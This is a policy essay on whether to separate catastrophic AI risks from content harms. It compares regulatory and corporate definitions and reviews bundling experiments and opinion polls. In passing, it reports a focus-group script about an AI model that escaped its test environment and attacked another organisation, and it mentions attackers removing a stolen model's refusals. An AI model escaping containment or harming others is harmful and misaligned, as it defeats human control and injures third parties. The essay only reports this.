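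OpenAI does not separate the uses it forbids by severity. Its *Usage policies* (2025) put harassment, defamation, the promotion of suicide, intimate images without consent, terrorism and weapons development in one list, under a general right to "safety and security". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company may withdraw access from anyone who tries to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. A user can therefore lose their account under the same rules for threatening a former wife or for seeking to culture anthrax.

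OpenAI gives extreme risks their own definition, tests and committee, but has a single set of rules for users. This arrangement lets the company set priorities under one broad label, as the term "severe harm" does for Google DeepMind.

### A benchmark that counts weapons and insults together

Buyers of AI products often want a single test for everything that could go wrong in a conversation. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, offers one called AILuminate. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, and half of the prompts are secret so that developers can't train their models on the official test.

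AILuminate classifies harms by type and takes little account of their scale. According to the AI Alliance, an industry group, a reply fails in the weapons category if it enables, encourages or endorses making or using such weapons. A chatbot that merely praises nerve gas can therefore fail in the same category as one that explains how to make it, although praise doesn't help anyone make it. This makes sense for a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers, because the bank wants neither reply. But it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how much a model would help a terrorist.

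MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reported incidents by both type and severity. It sorts them by 13 types of harm and gives each type a separate rating from negligible to catastrophic, so any type of harm could be rated catastrophic. Like SB 53, the tracker misses damage that builds up slowly over many incidents, because it rates each incident on its own.

### AI-made sexual images of children

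Suppose a man takes photographs of 60 pupils from a school's website and uses an AI model to turn them into sexual images. Nobody dies, but the harm to the children may last for years.

SB 53 does not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the model did not help with a weapon, act by itself or escape anyone's control. That would be true even if a court accepted the psychological damage as serious injury to more than 50 people. OpenAI's two frameworks for extreme risks also leave it out. The European code includes such images among the examples that companies must consider, but they would probably not count as specific to the most advanced models, because smaller image generators can already make them. If one of the children suffered serious mental harm and the man had used a model that the code covers, the developer would still have to report it within 15 days.

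OpenAI's rules for users are much stricter on child sexual exploitation than its frameworks are. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* forbids anyone to use its services to sexualise a person under 18, and describes protections before and after a model's release. The AILuminate benchmark lists child sexual exploitation as its own category of physical hazard, alongside indiscriminate weapons. But it tests only written replies, so it would not show whether a model can generate sexual images of children.

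| Border | What it mainly follows | AI-made sexual images of children |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Severity, plus one of three routes | Outside |
| European Commission: the code's four named risks | Type of harm, if specific to the most advanced models | Outside, but on the list of examples to consider |
| European Commission: incident reports | Harm that has already happened, even to one person | Inside, if a child suffers serious harm |
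| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Severity, plus four other criteria | Outside |
| OpenAI: usage policies | Type of conduct | Inside |
| MLCommons: AILuminate | Type of harm in a written reply | Inside as a category, though it tests no pictures |
| MIT: AI Incident Tracker | Type and severity, rated separately | Inside, as a type of its own |

None of these borders follows political agreement. One that did would group the images with the engineered virus, because people in every party want to prevent both, and would leave the mocking cartoon on the other side. A border based on mass casualties groups the images with the cartoon. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to split "AI safety" into catastrophes and content, since the content half would include both the most popular rules in the field and the most disputed ones. A campaign that dropped all content rules to avoid a fight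 about bias would also drop the rules that protect children, which might have brought it allies.

Agreement would be a bad legal test, though, because it can disappear after one election, and a party could remove any subject from a regulator's remit by starting to object to it. Agreement is more useful to a campaign deciding which issues to combine than to a legislature writing a lasting definition.

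### Why engineers cannot follow the legal line

A law can define a harm by its result, such as the number of people it kills, but an engineer has to stop the harm earlier, when the only evidence is a request and a draft of the reply. A student and a terrorist might ask the same question about growing bacteria, and nothing in the question shows how many people will die. Engineers therefore block topics and patterns of behaviour, and inevitably block some harmless requests too.

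Developers also use much the same methods to prevent catastrophic and content harms. They can start by filtering the training data. OpenAI removes sexual material involving children, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details efforts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, and a developer can similarly remove instructions for making pathogens. After refusal training, which already covered both kinds of harm in GPT-4, developers add classifiers to check what users ask and what the model produces, and employees review the worst cases and close accounts. To address a different harm, a company needs new examples, new instructions and people who understand the subject, but it can keep most of the same tools and processes.

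OpenAI calls its combined protections a "safety stack" and says they also cover many harms below its threshold for severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools against systemic risks, and a platform that removes hate speech would use all four.

The methods differ more when a company wants to know how dangerous a model is. To test for weapons uplift, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. Specialists write the questions for its biological tests, which cover the process from the first idea for a weapon to its release. A test like AILuminate instead measures how the finished product replies with its refusals in place. Testing for sexual images of children needs a third approach, because a tester can ask about laboratory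 steps without making a virus but can't get a model to produce such an image without creating forbidden material.

Security against theft also matters more for catastrophic risk than for content harms. The European Commission says companies should consider attackers such as a team equivalent to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Thieves who copied an advanced model could remove its refusals and ask it about pathogens. They could also make it draw offensive cartoons, but free models can already do that.

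A company or government could therefore put its weapons specialists and security staff in a separate unit, under any name it liked. The unit could measure the danger on its own, but to reduce it, the unit would still need the people who train the model and run its filters, who also handle the offensive cartoons.

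## Whether joining two issues wins or loses public support: experiments on climate policy

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires companies to test whether their AI models give help with weapons, and someone proposes adding rules on offensive content. Of 100 voters, 40 want both measures, 25 want only the testing, 15 want only the content rules and 20 want neither. Testing alone has 65 supporters. The package could have more or fewer, depending on how many of the voters who want only one measure would support both together.

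| Voters | Testing alone | Package, if disliking one part is enough to reject it | Package, if liking one part is enough to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 want both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 want only testing | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 want only content rules | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 want neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supporters | 65 | 40 | 80 |

Real electorates probably fall between these extremes. If *a* is the share of the testing-only voters who accept the package anyway, and *c* is the share of the content-only voters who do, then:

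package support = 40 + 25*a* + 15*c*

The package has more support than testing alone only if it gains more voters from the 15 who want only content rules than it loses from the 25 who want only testing. Even if all 15 accept it, it has to keep more than 10 of the 25. If half of each group accepts it, the package has 60 supporters, fewer than testing alone but more than the 55 who want content rules. It would then hurt the campaign for weapons testing and help the campaign for content rules, so the two campaigns could disagree about a joint bill even if both judge public opinion correctly.

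The numbers change if the added measure is more popular. Suppose it protects children, and of 100 voters, 62 want both measures, 3 want only testing, 23 want only child protection and 12 want neither. Testing alone still has 65 supporters. Adding child protection could lose at most 3 of them and gain up to 23 others, so the package would have between 62 and 88.

Arithmetic can't show whether people who like one part of a bundle and dislike another will support it. *All or Nothing* (2026) examines this choice among American voters, who face it when a ballot measure contains several provisions. Psychology gives no clear prediction. In *Policy Bundling to Overcome Loss Aversion*, Milkman, Mazza and colleagues proposed bundling as a remedy for the lack of support that policies with net benefits often face because people feel losses more strongly than gains. But the same tendency could lead someone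 to oppose a bundle if the part they dislike matters more to them than the part they like.

The best experimental evidence comes from climate policy. American politicians have proposed joining climate measures to jobs programmes, health insurance, racial justice, road building and deregulation, so researchers have had realistic packages to test. Some of these additions appeal to both parties and others divide them. Researchers can measure how an addition changes support by randomly assigning people to see a climate policy either alone or with the addition.

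### Adding jobs and housing to a climate package

Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes ran the best-known of these experiments in the summer of 2019. A few months earlier, Democrats in Congress had introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution combining a ten-year shift to clean energy with jobs and social programmes. The three political scientists wanted to know whether this combination increased public support. According to the abstract of their 2020 paper, they tested 40 climate, social and economic policies on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans.

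They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers pick each package's features at random and then calculate how much each feature adds to support on average, whatever else the package contains. *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change* (Bergquist 2019), a talk for state legislators, lists some of the features. A package could include a carbon tax, an economic policy such as a jobs guarantee or retraining for fossil fuel workers, and a social policy such as affordable housing or free college. It also had a sponsor, a total budget and a cost of $10, $35 or $55 a month.

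Adding economic policies to a climate package raised support by an average of 12 percentage points, and adding social policies raised it by 11, according to the researchers' summary, quoted by Common Dreams (2020). The gain from economic policies ranged from 6 to 14 points, and none of these policies lowered support among Republicans, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*. The researchers also found that bundling worked especially well among people of colour.

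Two of the social policies, government-run health insurance and free college, made the package more popular overall but less popular with Republicans. Bergquist told the legislators, "Not all bundles are winners". A campaign that needs one favourable vote might accept losing some support in one party to gain more overall. That could be a mistake for work on catastrophic risk, which has to survive changes of government.

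In May 2020 the same team surveyed 1,049 Americans about spending to revive the economy during the pandemic, this time with climate policy as the addition. Including investment in wind and solar power raised support for a spending package by 8.5 points and did not lower it among Republicans, so an issue can sometimes gain by joining a larger bill with a different main purpose.

Bergquist and her colleagues also asked people directly whether they preferred to deal with climate change alone or as part of a broader programme. Of those who answered, 68% wanted the broader programme, 18% wanted climate policy alone and 14% wanted neither. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the question's examples of social and economic issues were "jobs, education, and healthcare", which all sound attractive in the abstract. People who like the idea of a broad programme may also still reject the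 one a legislature writes.

### Adding one policy at a time

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reported a much less encouraging result four years later, in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. They surveyed 2,521 US adults, half liberal and half conservative, in August and September 2021 and randomly divided them into five groups. Everyone rated the same four climate policies: a carbon tax with revenue returned as monthly cheques, research funding, tax incentives for clean energy, and a requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. One group saw these policies alone, and each of the other four saw them paired with one kind of addition.

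The social justice group saw one of three measures. One was a commission to monitor how policies affect marginalised communities, and another was a commission to monitor how they affect women and racial minorities. The third would award at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by women or minorities. The redistribution group saw higher taxes on households earning more than $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public option for health insurance, or support for unions and unionised clean-energy jobs. The infrastructure group saw upgrades to roads, bridges and railways, and the last group saw a pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

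Participants chose one of four answers, which the researchers scored from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). The table's liberal and conservative columns exclude people who called themselves "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| Added policy | Change in average support | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
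| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Pause on EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

No addition raised support. Social justice and the pause on regulation both lowered it, while the changes for redistribution and infrastructure were too small to distinguish from zero. One step on the answer scale equals 0.333, so a fall of 0.05 is equivalent to about 15 in every 100 people moving one step towards opposition, and a fall of 0.08 to about 24.

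The two additions that lowered support each lost people on one side without winning any on the other. Conservatives liked the climate policies less when social justice was added, and liberals liked them no better. The pause on regulation made liberals less supportive without making conservatives more so, and support also fell among people who were somewhat conservative. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to what they dislike in a package than to what they like.

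A smaller gap between the parties can be a poor measure of success, as the results for the pause on regulation show. The gap halved because liberals' support fell towards the conservatives' lower level. This was the only statistically significant change in polarization, though the wider gap under social justice came close (*p* = 0.08). A bill that joined weapons testing to a ban on other AI rules might narrow the gap in the same way. Its sponsors could point to unusually even support across the parties, even though the bill had lost many of the people who originally supported testing.

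The infrastructure result is evidence against the hope that a policy will gain support when it is paired with a popular one. Most Americans in both parties want better roads, but adding roads to a carbon tax neither raised nor lowered support compared with the tax alone. Marshall and colleagues didn't ask what each person thought of the added policy by itself, so their data cannot show how people who liked only one half of a pair decided whether to support both together.

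### Packages with four policies

A larger experiment in Germany and the United States looked more closely at how people weigh the parts of a package. About 9,100 participants compared pairs of proposals to reduce either meat eating or driving fossil-fuel cars. At first, each proposal contained only one measure: a tax, a restriction on consumers, a standard for producers, or government support for low-emission products. About 3,000 of the participants then compared packages that combined all four types at different levels of strictness.

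Combining the measures reduced the effect of an unpopular one. A large tax increase on its own made Americans 27.2 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, compared with 18.2 points when it was part of a package. In Germany, the effect fell from 15.0 to 8.9 points. Adding popular measures could also make up for a tax. A predicted 59% of Germans would choose a package that combined a high tax on fossil fuels with generous support for cleaner transport, much stricter standards for car makers and no limits on driving into cities. Without anything to compensate for the tax, the share was 30%.

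These figures rule out the simplest pessimistic view, that one disliked part is enough to make people reject a package. But they don't support the most optimistic view either. Popular measures lost more of their influence inside a package than taxes and restrictions did, which suggests that people focus on the parts they dislike when a proposal is complicated. People in both countries also saw packages as slightly more restrictive than single measures.

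Participants had to choose one of two proposals, so the percentages measure only how popular a package was relative to the alternatives. A package that 59% chose would not necessarily win a vote against doing nothing.

### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mostly because the studies combined climate policy with different issues. Bergquist and her colleagues found the clearest gains in support for jobs, housing and wages, while Marshall and colleagues found losses with social justice and deregulation. Matt Burgess, one of Marshall's co-authors, offered an explanation in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*. He described the average American as economically liberal and socially conservative, which would make redistribution more popular than either social justice or a pause on regulation.

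The results still differ on economic policies, which increased support in 2019 and made no difference in 2021. The two studies' lists of economic policies both included unionised clean-energy jobs and a form of public health insurance, but Marshall and colleagues had no jobs guarantee or minimum wage, and Bergquist's list had no tax on high earners.

The methods also differed. In a conjoint experiment, each person sees a package of several policies with a sponsor and a monthly cost, and an attractive policy may matter more when the package states a cost. Marshall and colleagues left out costs and sponsors and added one policy at a time, because they thought this was closer to how the public usually encounters a proposal.

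Chance may explain some of the difference. The estimated effect of redistribution was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.02, so the true effect could plausibly be between about −0.04 and 0.04. If 12 people in 100 moved from slight opposition to slight support, the average would rise by 0.04, which is at the top of that range. The experiment therefore does not firmly rule out a gain as large as the one in 2019, although Marshall and colleagues got similar results when they simply counted supporters and opponents.

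Timing is a fairly weak explanation, because Republicans had begun to turn against the Green New Deal by April 2019, before Bergquist and her colleagues ran their experiment, and adding economic measures still did not reduce their support. Opinions may nonetheless have hardened by 2021, when a Democratic president had taken up some of the climate policies in the survey.

A study of Germany's 2023 heating law, *Not in My Basement* (Bechtel, Blossey and Michel, 2026), bears on the dispute, although it did not repeat either experiment. The law aimed to phase out fossil-fuel heating and offered a subsidy for some of the costs. The researchers surveyed 2,377 people and found that even the most favourable redesign of the law would not win a majority. About a third of respondents owned homes with fossil-fuel heating, but nearly half expected the law to affect them financially. Many seemed to have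 blamed it for earlier rises in energy prices. People who misunderstand what a policy will cost them may not respond to an addition meant to compensate them.

Bechtel and colleagues also cite a more hopeful result from a 2026 experiment by Tallent and others. Voters may accept a costly climate reform without receiving any payment if the government pairs it with symbolic restrictions on the behaviour of elites. An added measure can apparently win people over by making a policy seem fair, even when it gives them nothing.

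### When only the name changes

These experiments all varied what a government would do. The dispute over "AI safety" is partly about a name, and a smaller climate experiment tested the effect of a name. *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022) reports a survey of 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states in early 2021. One group rated an unnamed policy to cut greenhouse gas emissions, create millions of jobs and pay for infrastructure. Another group rated the same policy, described in almost the same words but called "the Green New Deal".

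The name lowered support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. McConnell reports this as 9.1 percentage points, but that figure measures the shift along the scale, not the number of supporters lost. Ratings fell by 0.93 points among Republicans and by 0.56 among people who leaned towards neither party or gave no answer. Democrats' ratings fell by 0.29, which could have been chance, so there was no sign that the name raised support even in the party that invented it. For a third group, McConnell added a warning about local drought, wildfires and heat waves, and the name still lowered support by 0.53 points.

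This is good evidence for the association mechanism, in which people judge a policy by whatever else its label brings to mind. But the Green New Deal did not have unpopular associations at first. McConnell cites national surveys by Gustafson and colleagues, which found that 81% of registered voters supported the proposal in December 2018, including 57% of conservative Republicans. Over the next four months, many more people heard of it and Republican support dropped sharply. A new name for preventing AI catastrophes might also poll well until politicians started fighting over it.

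Fewer than 1% of the people McConnell contacted completed the survey, and rural westerners are more Republican than the country as a whole. The effect could well be smaller in a national sample.

### When one speaker takes two positions

People may also turn against a policy because of its advocate's position on another issue. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, tested this outside climate policy, in experiments with about 6,500 US adults. In the main experiment, participants read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement. For some, the speaker also took a position on abortion. Bonomi had already asked participants for their own views on abortion, so he could compare those who agreed with the speaker with those who did not.

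When readers disagreed with the speaker about abortion, the argument for the trade agreement won about 13 percentage points less support than the same argument alone. Support for the agreement among these readers was about 11 points lower than among people who had read nothing. The same disagreement reduced the effect of the argument against the agreement by about 20 points. Agreeing with the speaker about abortion made no measurable difference in either case.

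This pattern suggests that if one organisation warns about bioweapons and also defends rules on offensive images, people who dislike those rules will discount the warning, while people who like them will find it no more convincing. In the voter example, the organisation would lose some of the 25 and gain few of the 15. But abortion arouses much stronger feelings than chatbot refusals do, so the loss would probably be smaller.

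Bonomi also found that the effect disappeared when he attributed the two statements to different sources. It persisted among political independents and when he described the speaker as non-partisan. For AI, this suggests that having different people speak about bioweapons and offensive images might protect support for the bioweapons work better than giving the two subjects different names while one company or institute speaks for both. Neither side of the naming dispute has emphasised this option.

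### How far the climate results apply to AI

Marshall's social justice measures fairly closely resemble contested AI rules. For example, a commission that monitors effects on women and racial minorities is similar to the guidance on algorithmic discrimination that the US AI Safety Institute was supposed to write. Infrastructure is the closest match for child protection, because both have bipartisan support. If these comparisons hold, adding rules on bias to a testing bill would reduce conservative support somewhat, while adding child protection would not raise or lower support much.

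The comparison between climate and AI policy is weakest on compensation. A carbon tax costs households money, and a jobs guarantee or a cheque gives them something in return. Testing AI models for weapons uplift costs most voters nothing they would notice, so they have no loss to offset, and a rule about offensive images would not compensate them if they did. The gains that Bergquist and her colleagues found may therefore have no equivalent in AI policy. But the losses in Marshall's and Bonomi's experiments came from disagreement about values, which AI content rules can also provoke.

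Participants in most of these studies also knew what had been added. Someone who reads that a carbon tax comes with a commission on racial equity is judging two policies, but someone who reads about the "AI Safety Institute" sees one name and may never learn that its work includes both pathogens and bias. If people don't make that connection, putting both issues under one name could reduce support much less than putting both in one law. But if they know the name mainly from chatbot refusals, it could reduce support even for a bill that contains no content rules, as the words "Green New Deal" reduced rural voters' support for a policy they otherwise liked better.

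Climate policy was also already polarized. Liberals and conservatives in Marshall's survey were 0.27 apart on the climate policies alone. Many people had settled views, which an added issue is less likely to change. If polls show that opinions on AI are less settled, an early association with either a divisive or a popular issue might affect support more than these experiments suggest.

None of this evidence concerns legislators, who often have other reasons to join two issues. Marshall and colleagues point out that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined large clean-energy investments with provisions for oil and gas producers, which helped win Senator Joe Manchin's vote. The sponsor of a weapons-testing bill could likewise add a child-protection clause to win over a few colleagues, and the bill might pass because of it even if the clause did not change any voter's mind.

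## What surveys and message tests about AI show

Nobody seems to have repeated the climate experiments for AI by asking some people to judge weapons testing alone and others to judge it together with rules on offensive images. Researchers have studied narrower questions, and the best of their experiments examine whether fear of one kind of AI harm reduces fear of another.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

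If the distraction argument is right, people who hear about extinction risk from AI should worry less about the harms it already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, with samples balanced for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group that read nothing. All five headlines were about catastrophic risks, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, depending on the group. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York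 Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with reading nothing.

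| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold that many tests would produce three or four false positives by chance alone. Only the results with an asterisk remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

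The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe and did not consistently reduce worry about anything else. In the first study, they increased worry about present harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (*p* = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

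These results are about individual readers, who don't have to choose between subjects the way an official with one budget does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, notes that the results leave open whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

The experiments are also less useful for the dispute over the label because they test whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms. People who want separate names have the opposite fear, that bias and offensive images will reduce support for work on bioweapons. One group read only about present harms, but the tests in the article concern the extinction headlines. Worry is also different from support. Someone can fear an engineered epidemic as much as before and still oppose the institute that works on it because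 the institute also takes positions on jokes.

A factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, put existential and present harms in two separate groups. People asked to rate both kinds of harm evidently don't merge them into a single worry about AI, which is modestly reassuring for defenders of a broad label.

### Which warnings people find compelling

Even if the two kinds of concern can coexist, a campaign still has to decide which to mention first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

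The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw four of the messages, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets, so each person saw each message about three times. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores around zero. The method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may give everything high marks.

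Messages about jobs scored best and those about children came second. The messages about children were also the most consistent, since all three did well. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24.

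Messages about catastrophic risk therefore did not all do poorly. People responded better to those about weapons than to those about extinction, and a campaign about engineered viruses could avoid much of the problem by not mentioning extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for extinction to people's reluctance to think about death, their weak grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any personal experience to compare it with. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

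MaxDiff scores are relative, so last place among six themes doesn't mean a message puts people off. The test also can't show whether a message about jobs makes anyone care more about bioweapons, because nobody answered questions about bioweapons policy afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over everyday harms could lead to rules, such as testing before release and independent audits, that also help prevent catastrophes. They call this spillover "not guaranteed" and warn that a campaign could stop at parental controls or age limits.

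Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper names no outside funder. In a press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic describes its purpose as using media and data to raise awareness of AI and encourage action. It therefore had an interest in finding that the public can be mobilised, and the results favour the kind of campaign it runs. But Trippenbach and colleagues write as members of the AI safety community who were themselves moved by warnings of extinction, so the finding that this theme came last did not flatter them.

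Search records give their argument some independent support. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Interest in regulation can follow a single death more readily than an expert statement about extinction, although searches are weak evidence of which rules people want.

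AI is still a minor issue for most voters. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a January 2026 survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. Legislators can ignore a large majority when those voters care more about many other issues, which is why campaigners are so interested in what moves people to act.

### From everyday harms to catastrophe

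The research firm Engagious came closer to testing whether concern about everyday harms leads to concern about catastrophic ones. In July and August 2026, it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with all four groups: first jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then a recent incident, then future catastrophes, and finally specific rules.

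The July script supported its warnings about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives with a plain account of a real incident in which an AI model had escaped its test environment and attacked another organisation. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Future risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

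This is encouraging for the argument that present harms can prepare people for graver ones, but every group heard about jobs and children first, so the test can't show whether the incident would have worked just as well alone. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, and added an admission that some of the risks sounded like Hollywood. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name the client who paid for the work. It also calls the opposing script's arguments "weak", which would make any message tested against them look better.

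In the July round, participants supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that may matter more to legislators. The rules included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaign for testing may therefore not have to convince anyone that a catastrophe is likely. If so, it has less need of everyday harms as a stepping stone than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose.

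Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted the government would enforce them competently.

### Two questions about testing AI models

Polls offer some evidence about labels, but it is easy to overinterpret. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American polling and research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Among both Democrats and Republicans, 72% supported a bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models. When the institute asked about tests for national security risks, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour.

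The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the two questions, and each combined safety with national security. The question about national security ended by asking whether people supported "government safety testing", and the question about the safety bill mentioned weapons and foreign adversaries. The results therefore can't simply be read as showing that the "safety" label unites the parties while "national security" raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats.

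The questions also differed in other ways, any of which might have affected the answers. The bill was a proposal before Congress that would require companies to run tests, while the national security tests were an existing arrangement between the companies and the federal government under President Trump. Among Democrats in the sample, 94% disapproved of Trump's performance. Each question also came with its own arguments for and against.

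Other questions in the same poll show how unstable the pattern is.

| Proposal | Who would act | Dangers named | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | Congress | Use as a weapon by "bad actors" | 72% | 72% |
| Safety tests by government experts | Federal government, with companies | Cyberattack, bioweapons, nuclear attack | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review | White House | "Serious risks" | 64% | 66% |
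| More focus on safety review than on opportunity | Federal government | Cyberattack, bioweapons, nuclear attack, threats to infrastructure | 74% | 62% |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal testing office | Congress | Cyberattack, bioweapons | 67% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI | "Policy makers" | Use by adversary nations | 61% | 72% |

The fourth proposal mentions the same weapons as the second, yet Democrats liked it more than Republicans did. Dislike of the president can't fully explain the result for the second proposal either, because Democrats were quite willing to support a review ordered by the White House.

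Chance could account for much of the rest. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, but it included only about 350 people from each party. A rough calculation that allows for the weighting puts the margin of error for the difference between the parties at about 10 points, so the nine-point gap might not exist.

The proposals that never mention safety are better evidence that security appeals to Republicans. Republicans were 11 points more favourable than Democrats to export controls and six points more favourable to cybersecurity rules for AI developers. The weapons messages in the MaxDiff test also did best with Trump voters, and the conservatives in the focus groups worried more than the liberals about China obtaining advanced chips. These results are consistent, but they concern what a policy does and whom it targets, and export controls would probably appeal to Republicans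 whatever they were called.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) designed and ran the poll itself. It has tied its polling to a political cause before. In its *New Polling* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for AI legislation, called the results "our polling" and said they showed the need for a law. AIPI reports that when it had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, the answers were similar. This gives some reassurance about AIPI's sample but not about its wording, since YouGov asked the same questions.

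One poll suggests that the sponsor of a policy matters as much as its name. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, asked YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans in May 2026. The institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported a White House plan to vet AI systems for safety. The two groups were about equally favourable when another question asked about testing AI for national security and for the well-being of children and families, without mentioning the White House.

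In that poll, 88% wanted tests for national security and 87% wanted tests for effects on children and families, so at least 75% must have wanted both. Adding child protection to a bill on weapons testing therefore risks losing few supporters, much as in the hypothetical case of the 62 voters who wanted both measures. The institute has an obvious interest in this result, but the two figures are so close that only a large bias could overturn the conclusion that both kinds of test are popular.

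### Where the parties agree and where they differ

Groups that want AI legislation often report that partisan differences are negligible. Other pollsters find this on some questions but not on others.

Republicans and Democrats are almost equally uneasy about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Their views on catastrophic risk are also fairly close. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by University of Massachusetts Amherst pollsters in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

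The gap widens when a question is about government. Pew found that the parties differed widely in how far they trusted the United States to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, mostly the same people. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) contains no question about catastrophic risk, but readers can use it to compare views on everyday harms with views on regulation. The table gives the June and July results.

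| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will harm personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI will harm children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| AI will harm the accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| AI will harm employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will harm the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

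The margin of error on each gap is seven or eight points, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the parties are no more divided over the accuracy of news, the subject closest to misinformation, than over jobs. Nearly half of Republicans expect AI to make news less accurate, but many of them would presumably still object to a government institute that decided which claims were false. People may contest content rules more because they disagree about who should judge than because they disagree about whether there is a problem. If so, a survey that covers only which harms people worry about will make contested rules look safer to include than they are.

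Conservatives in the focus groups accepted particular rules but not "regulation", which also fits the pattern of close agreement on dangers and wide disagreement about government. A campaign can probably reduce that disagreement by naming a test and saying who would run it.

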